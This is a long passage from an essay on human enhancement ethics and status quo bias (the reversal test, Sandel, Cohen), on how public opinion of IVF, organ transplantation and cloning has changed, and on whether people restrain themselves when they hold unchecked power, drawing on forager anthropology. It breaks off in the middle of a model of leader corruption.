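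Natural selection has plausibly found the best size for the heart relative to the body. A defender of the present level of intelligence might say the same of intelligence, but this is much less plausible because conditions have changed. Large brains use a lot of energy, which mattered more when food was scarce, and babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal before surgeons could perform caesareans. Modern life also rewards reading and arithmetic, and selection never favoured traits for making lives good. Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that the preference for the status quo may still be adaptive to some degree. It may, but a caution that served people well in the ancestral environment could still be a poor guide to gene therapy.

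The same questions apply to lifespan. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, raised many doubts about extending life. It also said it "would not favor rolling back the average lifespan", but denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it needs to argue for that view.

They admit that the test is less decisive for very large changes. Someone can consistently think that living to 100 would be better than living to 80, and that living to 1,000 would be worse than either. This view only requires the best lifespan to fall somewhere in a very wide range, which would be no great coincidence. So people who object only to radical enhancement can pass the test by accepting a modest version.

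### Poison in the water supply

Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test. In their scenario, a chemical enters the water supply and can't be removed. It will cause everyone mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear, and if nobody does anything, everyone will become cleverer than people are today. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then add more of the chemical to the water to prevent this.

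Almost everyone would say no. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using the therapy even if there had never been a poison, since the result would be the same. They think this answers most of the earlier defences. People in the story would face any upheaval or danger a cleverer population might bring when the poison disappeared, and it still seems absurd to keep the poison.

Bostrom and Ord also suggest repeating the story. Suppose average intelligence starts at 100 on some scale, each poison takes away 5 points, and each therapy restores them. When the first poison disappears, the average rises to 105, and after ten rounds it is 150. They ask at which round people should refuse the therapy or preserve the brain damage. If there is no such round, a series of modest steps leads to a radical change.

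The story is less conclusive than it looks, because people may refuse to poison the reservoir more from horror at damaging people's brains than from a belief that higher intelligence is better. Bostrom and Ord say they are asking only about consequences, but people's answers to trolley dilemmas also depend on how someone causes a result.

The story also describes the rise in intelligence as a recovery from damage, and such descriptions can strongly affect people's judgements. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people from a disease for certain. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die. Someone who opposes enhancement but would let the poison disappear may also be judging the same change differently because it is described differently. This gives her reason to doubt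 both judgements, but it doesn't show which one to give up.

### Children as gifts

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, argues that enhancement would be objectionable even if it were safe and available to everyone. He rejects the common complaint that designed children would lose their autonomy, since no child chooses her own genes. He objects instead to the parents' wish to choose them, which he thinks expresses a "drive to mastery". Parents can't order the children they want, and he thinks this teaches them to accept what they did not choose. He calls this attitude "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May.

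Sandel does not object to medicine, which he thinks allows a child's natural capacities to flourish. He also accepts that parents should develop their children's talents, but thinks many already go too far, with relentless coaching in sport and schoolwork. Bostrom and Ord grant that his view may pass the reversal test, since he would apparently like parents to have less control over their children than they do now.

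Sandel also predicts that enhancement would make people responsible for traits that are now a matter of luck. A coach today can blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, but might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel expects solidarity to weaken too. People pool their risks through insurance partly because they don't know who will fall ill, and he thinks the successful share their wealth more willingly when they see their talents as good luck. If they came to see those talents as their own achievement, they might feel they owed nothing to anyone else.

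The second prediction is plausible for adults who enhance themselves but less so for children. A girl whose parents chose her genes would not have earned them, so she would have as much reason as anyone to think herself lucky. Sandel himself calls the danger to solidarity speculative. His point about parents is stronger, because people can already see what happens when a parent treats a child as a project. But his objection is to that attitude, and some parents might choose an enhancement without it, as calmly as they now choose a vaccine.

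### Keeping valuable things that already exist

Sandel leaves open whether human beings as they are now deserve to be kept. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's David. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to make an Eve that everyone agreed was more beautiful. Cohen's principle implies that he would still have had a reason not to. Someone willing to exchange David for a slightly better statue cares about the beauty it contains but not about the statue itself.

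Cohen applies the idea to people with the example of a man who gradually replaces his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. He calls the scene "ghastly". He would not even want to remove all of humanity's bad features, because they belong to the particular creatures that humans are. He argues for preserving human beings both because they have a certain value and because they are us.

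Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that, on Cohen's view, a preference for whatever happens to exist can be fully rational. Existing things of value give people a reason to keep them, and if other valuable things had existed, people would have had a reason to keep those instead. So if Cohen is right, someone may be reasonable in defending today's level of human intelligence even if she would have defended a different level just as firmly had humans evolved with it. Normally, such a preference would be suspicious because it seems to reflect only an attachment to the status quo.

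Parents likewise love the children they have, though they would have loved different children if they had had them, and nobody calls this a cognitive error. In Nebel's example from the Bible, Job loses his children and God later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to regret the exchange. A defender of the present level of human intelligence can therefore argue that raising or lowering it would destroy existing ways of life that deserve to be kept. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the benefits of greater intelligence might outweigh the loss.

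Cohen himself thought that justice always outweighs the reason to conserve. Since he also thought it unjust for some people to do worse through bad luck, Pugh and colleagues suggest that his principles might require enhancing those born with fewer talents.

Other philosophers explain the attachment differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists can count a statue's historical significance as part of its value, which would explain many of Cohen's cases without his principle. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to preserve things on people's attachments, which are painful to break. If that is the only reason, it would be weaker for a generation that grew up with enhancement and was attached to it instead.

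All these accounts apply only if something valuable would disappear. All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's examples, is still the same college after getting plumbing and electricity, but a glass tower in its main quad would spoil it. A pill that slightly improved memory would be more like the plumbing. A drug that stopped ageing would preserve people and abilities that already exist, so Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's view supports it. Replacing every human body with a machine would be more like the tower. Cohen's argument is therefore strongest against the radical changes for which the reversal test is least decisive.

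### Who approves of uploading a mind

Mind uploading, or moving a mind to a computer, is among the most radical forms of enhancement. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues told 952 people in the United States and Finland about a scientist who fills his brain with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each to a computer. Then his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

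In all four studies, people who cared more about moral purity, for example by valuing chastity, condemned the scientist more. So did people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, in the two studies that measured this. Worry about germs made no difference. Fans of science fiction were consistently more approving.

This seems to support the suspicion that people object because they feel disgust or because uploading is unfamiliar, but the evidence is limited. In the last study, purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together accounted for only about 9% of the variation in people's judgements. Participants also didn't find the procedure very disgusting, rating it below 3 on average on a seven-point scale. When the researchers randomly varied whether the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, approval stayed about the same. They conclude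 that people object to the transfer itself, but that experiment had only 160 participants and could have missed a modest effect.

People who already like the idea of enhancement may be more likely to read science fiction, so the link between science fiction and acceptance doesn't show that familiarity makes people more accepting. The same doubt applies to *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities*, which reports that science-fiction fans and younger people are more willing to accept cognitive enhancement. In that study, concern for purity predicted nothing beyond what other traits explained. Opinion on IVF improved as it became familiar, but people had also seen that the children were healthy. A novel about uploading can make the idea familiar without providing evidence that it works.

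Some of the disagreement may be about what happens to the scientist. Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who were more anxious about death tended to approve of uploading, which suggests that they saw it as a way to survive. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, a later survey of 1,007 people, found the least approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered. Someone who thinks that the soul doesn't follow the copied neurons will see uploading as death rather than a way to escape it. In the story, the scientist wakes up, but readers may not believe it, just as many students didn't believe that Julie and Mark hadn't harmed their relationship.

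### What the enhanced would value

Even people who agreed on all the facts might disagree about whether life after enhancement was better. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen modern technology, let alone poetry or humour. Bostrom and Ord find this encouraging, because greater intelligence might bring other good things that nobody can imagine yet.

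But the people who judge that change a success are modern humans, who naturally value what modern humans can do. Similarly, by the tenth round of poisoning, the people deciding whether to accept another rise would already have an average intelligence of 145. They might welcome it for reasons that the people who accepted the first rise would not have cared about.

If enhanced people said they were glad, that would not settle the matter either. Nebel discusses the case of Erin, who wants to be a great dancer, fails, becomes a painter, and deliberately trains herself to prefer painting. Her new preference may be sensible, but it is weak evidence that painting was the better life for her all along. Enhanced people might also adapt their preferences to their situation. Mood enhancement makes the problem worse, because someone whose brain has been altered to make her content might approve of almost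 any life.

Bostrom and Ord compare enhancement to growing up. A six-year-old can't understand much of what adults care about, and nobody concludes that she should stay six. But adults remember being children, and a child can see how older children have turned out. Nobody has lived both before and after a radical enhancement, and anyone who did would use their enhanced mind to compare the two lives.

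Radical enhancement also makes it unclear whose considered judgement should be the standard of correctness. A woman offered a treatment that would radically enhance her mind might reflect as carefully as she can and decide to decline it. If she took it anyway, the person she became might reflect even more carefully and be glad she did. Each could be right by her own standard, and the woman has to choose before she can know what her enhanced self would think.

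## Public reactions to IVF, organ transplantation and cloning

Researchers can study whether people's first reactions to older medical technologies lasted, which they cannot yet do for radical enhancement because no one has lived with it for decades. The most common example is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to a womb. In July 1978 an Englishwoman, Lesley Brown, gave birth to Louise, the first child conceived this way.

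The usual account is that IVF horrified the public until a healthy baby was born, after which people quickly accepted it. The science writer Ronald Bailey gives this account in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* and predicts that people will also accept human cloning and genetic enhancement. The narrator of PBS's *Test Tube Babies* also says that many Americans were horrified. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against human cloning, replies that the first public reaction was "fascination and approval" and that some people are rewriting the history. Both sides have a motive, because if the public once hated IVF and was wrong, its present dislike of cloning looks less trustworthy.

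### Whether the public was ever hostile to IVF

The main evidence of early horror at IVF is a 1969 Louis Harris poll for *Life* magazine. Bailey reports that a majority of Americans believed producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", but he gives neither the percentage nor the full question. The poll also took place nine years before the first such baby was born. Someone could agree with that phrase about a laboratory technique and still want a doctor to use it for a couple who could not otherwise have a child.

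In the years between, the loudest critics were experts. The US Congressional Research Service's report *Genetic Engineering* (1972) attributes the strongest criticism to biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers. It notes that the public had not yet mounted concerted criticism, though public reactions to new advances seemed to border on fear. The sociologist Bernard Barber later told a federal advisory board that concern about IVF had stayed within "small and knowledgeable elites". Even the *Hastings Center Report*, a leading bioethics journal, published no article on human IVF in its first eight years.

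Gallup polled Americans within two weeks of Louise Brown's birth. According to Kiefer, in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, 60% favoured IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and could not have one otherwise. The appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) reprints the question. Interviewers explained that some people opposed the operation because they felt it was "not natural", while others favoured it because it would let a husband and wife have a child they could not otherwise have. They then asked which view was closer to the respondent's own.

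That wording probably raised support for IVF in the poll. It contrasted a vague objection with the happiness of a childless couple, and it offered no answer for respondents who worried about harm to the child or about discarded embryos. A Harris survey of 1,501 American women in the same week, also in the board's appendix, included separate questions about these concerns.

| American women in August 1978 who | Share |
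|---|---|
| approved of the procedure that produced Louise Brown | 52% |
| thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children | 85% |
| would prohibit it until further tests on birth defects | 63% |
| would let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one | 45% |
| thought it should be available to single women unable to have children | 22% |

Only 24% of the women disapproved of IVF, and another 24% were unsure. At least a third did not say they approved of it but thought married couples should be able to have it. A majority also wanted it stopped for the time being. These answers are compatible if the women liked the purpose of IVF but feared its risks. Quoting only one of the answers could make the public look enthusiastic or alarmed.

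By then people had also read and heard a good deal about the Browns. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, a study of the British press, describes coverage of the birth as "straightforwardly celebratory". Dow (2019) recounts in *Looking into the Test Tube* that the producer of a British documentary shown six weeks after the birth set out to convince viewers that IVF was morally acceptable. So the polls of August 1978 recorded what people thought after news coverage of a particular baby and her parents, rather than their untutored gut reactions.

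The best series comes from Australia, where pollsters asked about IVF for infertile married couples 14 times in twenty years. Approval was already high in 1981, at 77%, soon after the country's first IVF births. It fell by eight points the next year, perhaps because of publicity about discarded embryos, and reached 86% in 2001. There is no good evidence that a majority anywhere rejected IVF once it existed, although many people may have felt uneasy about the idea of test-tube babies in the 1960s.

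### Where opinion on IVF has and has not moved

Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reported that 82% of Americans in May 2024 considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong. But only 49% thought it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF, and 43% thought it wrong. In 1978, the women in the Harris survey divided 45% to 40% on discarding embryos. The two questions differ, and Harris asked only women, but the public seems little closer to agreement after nearly half a century of IVF.

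This makes sense if experience gave people reason to change their minds about only one of the two worries. Parents and doctors could see whether the children were healthy, but nothing they saw could show whether an embryo of a hundred cells has moral status. Many people have no firm view on that question. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), a quarter of Americans wanted to outlaw the destruction of embryos created in IVF, about a third opposed such a law, and four in ten did neither.

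Religious differences fit this explanation. In 1978, 51% of people who had been to church in the past week favoured IVF, compared with 65% of those who had not. In 2024, 63% of weekly churchgoers found it acceptable, compared with 91% of people who seldom or never attended services. Acceptance seems to have grown in both groups, but the gap between them roughly doubled. If the children's health had been the only concern, the gap should have narrowed.

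People can accept a technology and still hold inaccurate beliefs about it. *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology*, a survey of more than 6,000 people in six European countries, found that respondents tended to view IVF favourably but overestimate how often it works.

### Kass's objection and the first baby

One early objection to IVF concerned the risk to the child and did not depend on revulsion. In a 1971 article reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, Kass asked whether a couple's wish for a child entitled them to use a method that exposed the child to an unknown risk of deformity. A patient may accept the dangers of an untested operation, and parents may accept them for a sick child who needs treatment. But a child conceived by IVF was never ill and cannot consent. Kass thought IVF treated only the parents' desire, since the woman would remain infertile.

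There was little evidence to reassure Kass. In the best experiment on mice, nearly half of the transferred embryos had grown into apparently normal young, but these came from only 4% of the original eggs. Nobody had yet achieved IVF in monkeys. Kass wanted doctors to hold back until they could show that the procedure was safe, which he thought required at least the regular birth of normal monkeys. He also pointed out that tests on monkeys could not rule out mental disability in humans, and that researchers could fully measure the risk only through human births. Taken strictly, his rule could never have allowed IVF, because it prohibited the human births needed to show that the procedure was safe.

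Doctors did not meet even his minimum, since the first monkey conceived by IVF was born in 1983, five years after Louise Brown. But the people around her took the danger seriously. *A Baby Named Louise* describes how the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe and his colleague Robert Edwards would transfer an embryo only after the Browns agreed to a prenatal test, and to an abortion if it found anything abnormal. Doctors carried out more than 60 tests on Louise in her first days. The newspaper group that bought the story would pay in full only if she was not significantly malformed or mentally disabled, and the television documentary showed her naked so that nobody would suspect a hidden defect.

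One healthy baby was very weak evidence that IVF was safe. According to the 1972 report, about 5% of American babies were born with some congenital defect. If IVF had doubled that figure to 10%, the first baby would still have had a 90% chance of being healthy, compared with 95% if IVF added no risk, so Louise Brown's good health did almost nothing to distinguish the two possibilities. It was much stronger evidence against the fear that nearly all IVF children would be malformed. But even if IVF were perfectly safe, the first baby had about a one in twenty chance of some defect, and Brown has suggested that critics might have been able to stop IVF if she had been born with one.

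The millions of births that followed provided better evidence. Most IVF children are healthy, but they are more likely than other children to be born early and underweight, largely because doctors used to transfer several embryos at once, which led to many twins and triplets. IVF babies born singly also have a somewhat higher rate of birth defects, though their parents' infertility, rather than the IVF procedure, may explain part of the difference.

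The disaster that Kass thought possible didn't happen, but in 1971 he claimed only that nobody knew the risk, and he was right about that. Taking an unknown risk can be reckless even if it turns out well. It is harder for him to explain who would have been wronged if it had gone badly. Without IVF, Louise Brown would not have existed, so the procedure could have left her worse off only if her life had been worse than no life at all. Kass answers that nobody may choose hazards for a child in the same act as choosing to give it life. Many parents who conceive naturally also do this, and Kass accepts that his principle applies to them in one case, that of a couple who both carry the gene for the same severe disease. He thinks they should adopt.

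Most of the women in the Harris survey shared his concern about birth defects, and a record of healthy children could allay it. His broader fear, that laboratory conception would lead to cloning and damage the human family, is harder to check. Clinics now offer donated eggs, surrogacy and embryo testing, all of which IVF made possible. Whether these practices do the damage he feared depends on what one thinks a family should be.

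### Hearts, brain death and trust

Heart transplantation had a much worse start than IVF. In December 1967 the surgeon Christiaan Barnard gave a new heart to Louis Washkansky in Cape Town, who died of pneumonia 18 days later. Surgeons around the world performed about a hundred more heart transplants in 1968. Most of the patients died within months, and nearly all hospitals stopped performing the operation until better anti-rejection drugs arrived in the early 1980s.

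The deaths did not turn Americans against donating organs. In a January 1968 poll, about seven in ten said they would be willing to donate their organs after death. By 1979, all fifty states had adopted a law that let adults do this, according to the Ethics Advisory Board's appendix. As with IVF, there is little sign that most people were opposed at first and later changed their minds.

The serious dispute over transplantation was about when a donor is dead. A heart deteriorates quickly once it stops, so surgeons prefer to take it from someone whose brain has permanently stopped working but whose heart is still beating with the help of a ventilator. Such a patient is warm, has a pulse, and appears to breathe, a combination seen only in living people before ventilators came into use in the mid-twentieth century.

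In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat the permanent loss of brain function as death. One reason it gave was that the old definition caused controversy over obtaining organs, and this has led critics to suspect ever since that doctors redefined death to get them. American law now generally recognises a person as dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped.

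Denmark accepted brain death in 1990, later than any other country in western Europe. Parliament did so against the advice of the Danish Council of Ethics, which had recommended in the late 1980s that the heartbeat remain the test of death, partly because it matched how ordinary people experience a death. Support for organ donation in Danish surveys was very low in the 1980s and is now among the highest in Europe. This is a clearer reversal than anything in the history of IVF, and it happened even though a brain-dead body on a ventilator still looks alive. But Danes may have come to support donation without changing their view of death. A person can doubt that a brain-dead patient is quite dead and still support donation because they think there is nothing left to protect.

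In Japan a single case had the opposite effect. In August 1968 the surgeon Juro Wada transplanted the heart of a young man who had drowned into an 18-year-old, who survived for 83 days. Critics questioned whether the donor had really been beyond recovery and whether the patient had needed a new heart. Prosecutors investigated Wada but dropped the case for lack of evidence. Japanese surgeons did not transplant another heart until 1999, after a 1997 law recognised brain death for people who had agreed in writing to donate. A later reform let families consent when the patient had left no instructions. Japan still has only about one deceased donor a year for every million people, compared with more than forty in the United States.

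Traditional ideas about the body, which some writers cite, may partly explain Japanese reluctance about organ transplantation, but the Wada case also gave people an ordinary reason to distrust the doctors who would declare them dead. A country's first experience of a new procedure is partly a matter of luck. Britain's first IVF birth produced a healthy baby, while the surgeon who performed Japan's first heart transplant was investigated for homicide.

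About nine in ten American adults now say they support organ donation, but recent events have tested that support. Many donations follow circulatory death. In these cases, doctors withdraw life support from a patient who is not brain-dead but is not expected to recover, wait for the heart to stop, and then usually wait about five more minutes before surgeons begin. Some teams then block blood flow to the brain and restart circulation inside the body to preserve the organs. Critics object that if circulation can be restarted, it had not stopped irreversibly, so the patient did not meet that standard for death.

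In 2025 US health officials reported on 351 cases in which organ donation was authorised but did not go ahead, all handled by an organ procurement organisation in the Kentucky region. They found worrying features in 103 of the cases and concluded that at least 28 patients might not have been dead when organ procurement began. After news reports about such cases, far more people than usual removed their names from donor registers.

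These people were probably reacting to the news that surgeons might not always wait until the donor is dead, rather than feeling an old horror of transplants again. Supporters of donation had always assumed that surgeons do wait. If decades of transplants had simply numbed the public, the news should have had less effect.

### Why opinion on cloning has stayed put

In 1997, shortly after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, 89% of Americans in a CNN/Time poll said that cloning human beings was morally unacceptable, and 74% said it was against God's will. Gallup has asked a similar question almost every year since 2001. The share calling human cloning morally wrong was 88% in 2001 and 86% in May 2026, and it has never fallen below 81%.

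Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* shows that most of the behaviors it tracks have become more acceptable to Americans, but cloning has not. Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations, for example, rose from 40% in 2001 to 64% in 2025, while acceptance of cloning animals slipped from 31% in 2001 to a record low of 27% in 2026. That low may have little to do with cloning, since acceptance of birth control and gambling also reached record lows in 2026, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

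The simplest explanation for why opinion on human cloning has not changed is that people have learned nothing that should change it. No one has shown that a cloned child exists. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement announced the birth of one in December 2002 but never produced any proof. Human cloning is therefore in the same position as IVF in 1969, when Harris asked people about it before any IVF baby had been born.

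There is little demand for human cloning. Infertile couples can usually turn to IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary, and few people need a genetic copy of themselves. Cloning is also hazardous. When Chinese researchers announced in 2018 the first monkeys cloned by the method used to create Dolly the sheep, they had placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two living infants. By Kass's standard for IVF, which required that the procedure regularly produce normal monkeys, human cloning would still be indefensible.

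Fewer people object to cloning when they can see a benefit. In Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998), a survey of 1,031 Americans, 33% approved of cloning to give infertile couples more embryos, but only 13% approved of it to let parents have a twin of their child later. When Gallup asked about particular uses in 2002, 90% opposed cloning designed to result in the birth of a human being, while 59% favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants. Both Gallup questions used the word "cloning", so the word alone can't explain the opposition.

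Such differences let opposing politicians each cite a majority. The New Atlantis recalls a 2006 Senate debate in which Dianne Feinstein cited a poll showing that 72% of Americans supported stem cell research, while Sam Brownback argued that a large majority opposed all human cloning. Both could have been right, because researchers hoped to obtain some stem cells by cloning embryos, and respondents' answers might depend on whether the interviewer mentioned the stem cells or the cloning.

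Polls on animal cloning suggest that people do not get used to every new technology in time. Cloned animals have existed for three decades, and companies sell clones of dead pets, yet public opinion is no more favorable than in 2001. Hearing that a technology exists is evidently not enough to make people accept it. Most people have never met a cloned animal or had any use for one, whereas many have a friend or relative who needed help to conceive.

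Bailey predicted that most people would accept human cloning once the first healthy clone was born. That has not happened, so his prediction remains untested. But polls have stayed steady, which counts against his broader view that people's initial revulsion fades with time.

### Correction, habit and self-interest

People may lose their aversion to a practice because they have learned that it was mistaken or, as Kass warned, because they have got used to the harm. They may also have begun to benefit from the practice and stopped caring about what was wrong with it.

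The growing acceptance of IVF looks mostly like a correction in response to evidence. Fears about the children's health faded as the children grew up, while opinion on embryos, about which there was no new evidence, stayed divided. If people had only been getting used to IVF, both objections would be expected to fade. Self-interest had some influence, but not an overwhelming one. In a Harris survey, 61% of women who had had trouble conceiving because of a problem of their own approved of IVF, compared with 52% of all women. Self-interest also does not always mean bias, since these women knew better than most what it is like to want a child and be unable to have one.

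Later approval of IVF and organ transplantation is biased evidence about whether either practice wrongs anyone, because those who may be harmed cannot give their views. Surveys can include parents of IVF children and patients with new hearts, but embryos have no opinions, and a donor whom doctors declared dead too early cannot answer.

Lobotomy shows that a new medical procedure can win praise despite doing serious harm. Surgeons cut connections in the front part of the brain to treat severe mental illness, and many newspapers in the 1930s and 1940s presented the operation as a wonder. Its inventor, Egas Moniz, shared a Nobel Prize in 1949. American surgeons performed it on about 40,000 people before antipsychotic drugs and a growing awareness of the damage discredited it. Relatives and hospital staff often reported that patients were calmer, but many were calmer because they could no longer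 care about much, which also made them unlikely to protest.

Eugenic sterilization, meant to stop supposedly unfit people from having children, was popular too. Indiana passed the first such law in 1907, about thirty states followed, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in 1927. In a 1937 poll for *Fortune* magazine, about two thirds of Americans supported compulsory sterilization of people then called mental defectives. Authorities sterilized more than 60,000 people under these laws. The Congressional Research Service noted in 1972 that many policies of this kind had little or no basis in scientific fact. Better science helped discredit them, but people also came to think that the state had no right to sterilize even someone whose disability was hereditary.

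In both cases, too few people felt revulsion early enough for it to serve as a public warning, though some did object. Pope Pius XI condemned both compulsory sterilization and contraception in a 1930 letter. Judged by what most people think today, he was right about compulsory sterilization and wrong about contraception.

### A fair test of first reactions

Lists of mistaken aversions, such as Bailey's, which includes contraception, artificial insemination and IVF, leave out cases in which people recoiled from a proposal and never regretted it. In 1983 an American doctor, H. Barry Jacobs, proposed a business that would buy kidneys from poor people and sell them to patients. The idea caused an outcry, and Congress banned the trade in organs the following year. Nearly every country still prohibits it, though some economists argue that the ban leads to more deaths. Few people remember Jacobs,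 because the law stopped the practice before there were satisfied customers or milestones to commemorate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that historians could follow 100 medical novelties from the beginning:

| First public reaction | Later proved harmful | Later proved harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Welcome | 7 | 63 | 70 |

Suppose 30 new practices repelled people at first, and the 10 that proved harmful were abandoned. Anyone who looked only at practices still in use would find 20 early aversions, all of them mistaken. Across all 30, aversion would still be wrong twice as often as it was right. But if one in three of the practices that repelled people were harmful, compared with one in ten of those they welcomed, aversion would be a good reason to test a practice carefully, though a poor reason to ban it. A list of famous false alarms can't show whether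 the real figures are anything like these.

A fair test would cover new procedures chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those that doctors tried briefly and dropped. Pollsters would need to ask about each one early, in neutral words, and keep asking the same question. The 1969 and 1978 polls on IVF did not meet this standard, so they can be used to support two opposite histories of the public's reaction. Researchers would also have to separate the public's reaction from that of experts, because the fiercest early critics of IVF were scholars who gave reasons for their objections.

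The hardest part of testing whether these fears were mistaken is judging them without relying on later approval. Otherwise, any practice that lasts long enough to become normal would count as vindicated. Researchers can check some fears easily enough by counting birth defects, deaths and organ donors wrongly declared dead. But counting can't settle whether destroying an embryo is wrong, or whether a cloned girl's suffering from knowing whose copy she is outweighs her gladness to be alive, so the test would cover only part of what worried people.

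Cloning could still provide one good case. If someone produces a cloned child, pollsters will have decades of answers to a nearly unchanged question, which nobody had for IVF when Louise Brown was born. It would help if pollsters also asked people now what they expect to go wrong and what evidence would change their minds.

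## Whether restraint survives unprecedented power

Unlike IVF, near-total power over other people can't be tried and then reversed, because whoever held it could stop anyone from taking it away. So it would help to know beforehand how people treat those who can't resist them.

Most people who could rob or bully someone weaker don't do it. They may hold back because others would punish them, or because they would feel ashamed even if nobody found out. Usually both reasons apply, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters. If someone became so powerful that nobody could punish him, only shame would be left to restrain him.

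### How foragers deal with would-be chiefs

A !Kung hunter in the Kalahari who has killed a large animal sits down quietly instead of announcing it. When someone asks what he saw, he says he is no good at hunting. The people who help him carry the meat home complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief. The !Kung refuse to tolerate a boaster, he said, because "someday his pride will make him kill somebody".

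In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999) argues that humans tend to dominate one another, as chimpanzees do, and that the weaker members of a band stay free only by joining forces against anyone who tries. He thinks this pressure explains why nomadic foragers live without powerful chiefs, and he calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy.

A band can often restrain a domineering member just by mocking him. When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they made it clear they found him funny. Bands can also ignore a leader's orders or move away from him, as Geronimo's Apache followers did when his plans became almost suicidal. As a last resort they kill him, often choosing one of his own relatives to do it so that nobody will take revenge. Even the strongest hunter is vulnerable, because he has to sleep and his neighbours have weapons made for large game. In one Arctic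 colony of Inuit outcasts, a bully took another man's wife and taunted him, then took a second man's wife and forbade that man to speak to her. One of the husbands and another man killed the bully.

The evidence for the harsher measures is thin. Boehm went through scores of ethnographies and found only a few dozen usable reports, too few for statistical analysis. Many of the executions were described by foragers rather than seen by an anthropologist. He knew of no nomadic band in which a bully had ruled for life, but he mentions a shaman in Greenland who had killed repeatedly and whose frightened neighbours had not acted against him by the time the reports end.

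Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, tested the theory more systematically by coding 666 passages about four African peoples. Among the Mbuti, Hadza and San, people united against those who tried to dominate them. The Okiek, who inherit beehives and control access to honey, had fewer such checks. Exile and bloodshed were rare, partly because the threat was usually enough. However, African foragers are among the most egalitarian known, and in the researchers' initial search for material on foragers worldwide, the passages they read described hierarchy more often than equality.

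Other critics doubt that our ancestors all lived like the !Kung. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, review evidence from 34 regions that people without agriculture often lived in large, settled and unequal societies. Even the !Kung may have had stronger leaders before outsiders took control of their land in the 1920s. Wiessner (2022), in *Hunter-gatherers*, adds that anthropologists have mostly described hunters being mocked while everyone was hungry for meat. Once people have eaten, they keep retelling the story of the hunt, and the hunter's reputation rises.

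These objections make it less likely that humans evolved only among equals, but they do less to weaken the idea that equality, where it exists, depends on people who push back. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) strengthen that idea in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*. They find that supposedly egalitarian societies are unequal in many ways, including between men and women, and they attribute the equality that does exist largely to individuals defending their own food, status and freedom. Research described in Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* also supports the idea, since it found that the Hadza often share because others demand it.

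How men behaved at home may be the best clue to how much of their restraint was internal. Boehm observes that men who dared not give orders to other men often had legitimate and "relatively unrestrained" authority over their wives and children. He doesn't measure how harshly they used it. Most parents everywhere are gentle with infants who could not resist them, but parental love is a poor model for how a ruler would feel about strangers.

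More tentatively, Boehm suggests that thousands of generations of suppressing bullies may have changed human nature by making selfishness less advantageous and letting altruism spread. If so, part of people's restraint is now internal. But it would have evolved where a man who ignored it risked being deserted or killed, so the threat of punishment would always have reinforced it. A ruler whom nobody could resist would face no such threat, and his internal restraint would be operating in conditions it did not evolve for.

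### Three explanations for bad behaviour in power

Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others who can't do the same in return. When powerful people behave badly, it is hard to tell why. Selfish people may want power more, or having power may make people more selfish. Power may also remove the penalties that kept people in line, without changing their character.

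Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, offer a simple model that helps to separate these explanations. With some letters changed, it is:

U = L + gx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

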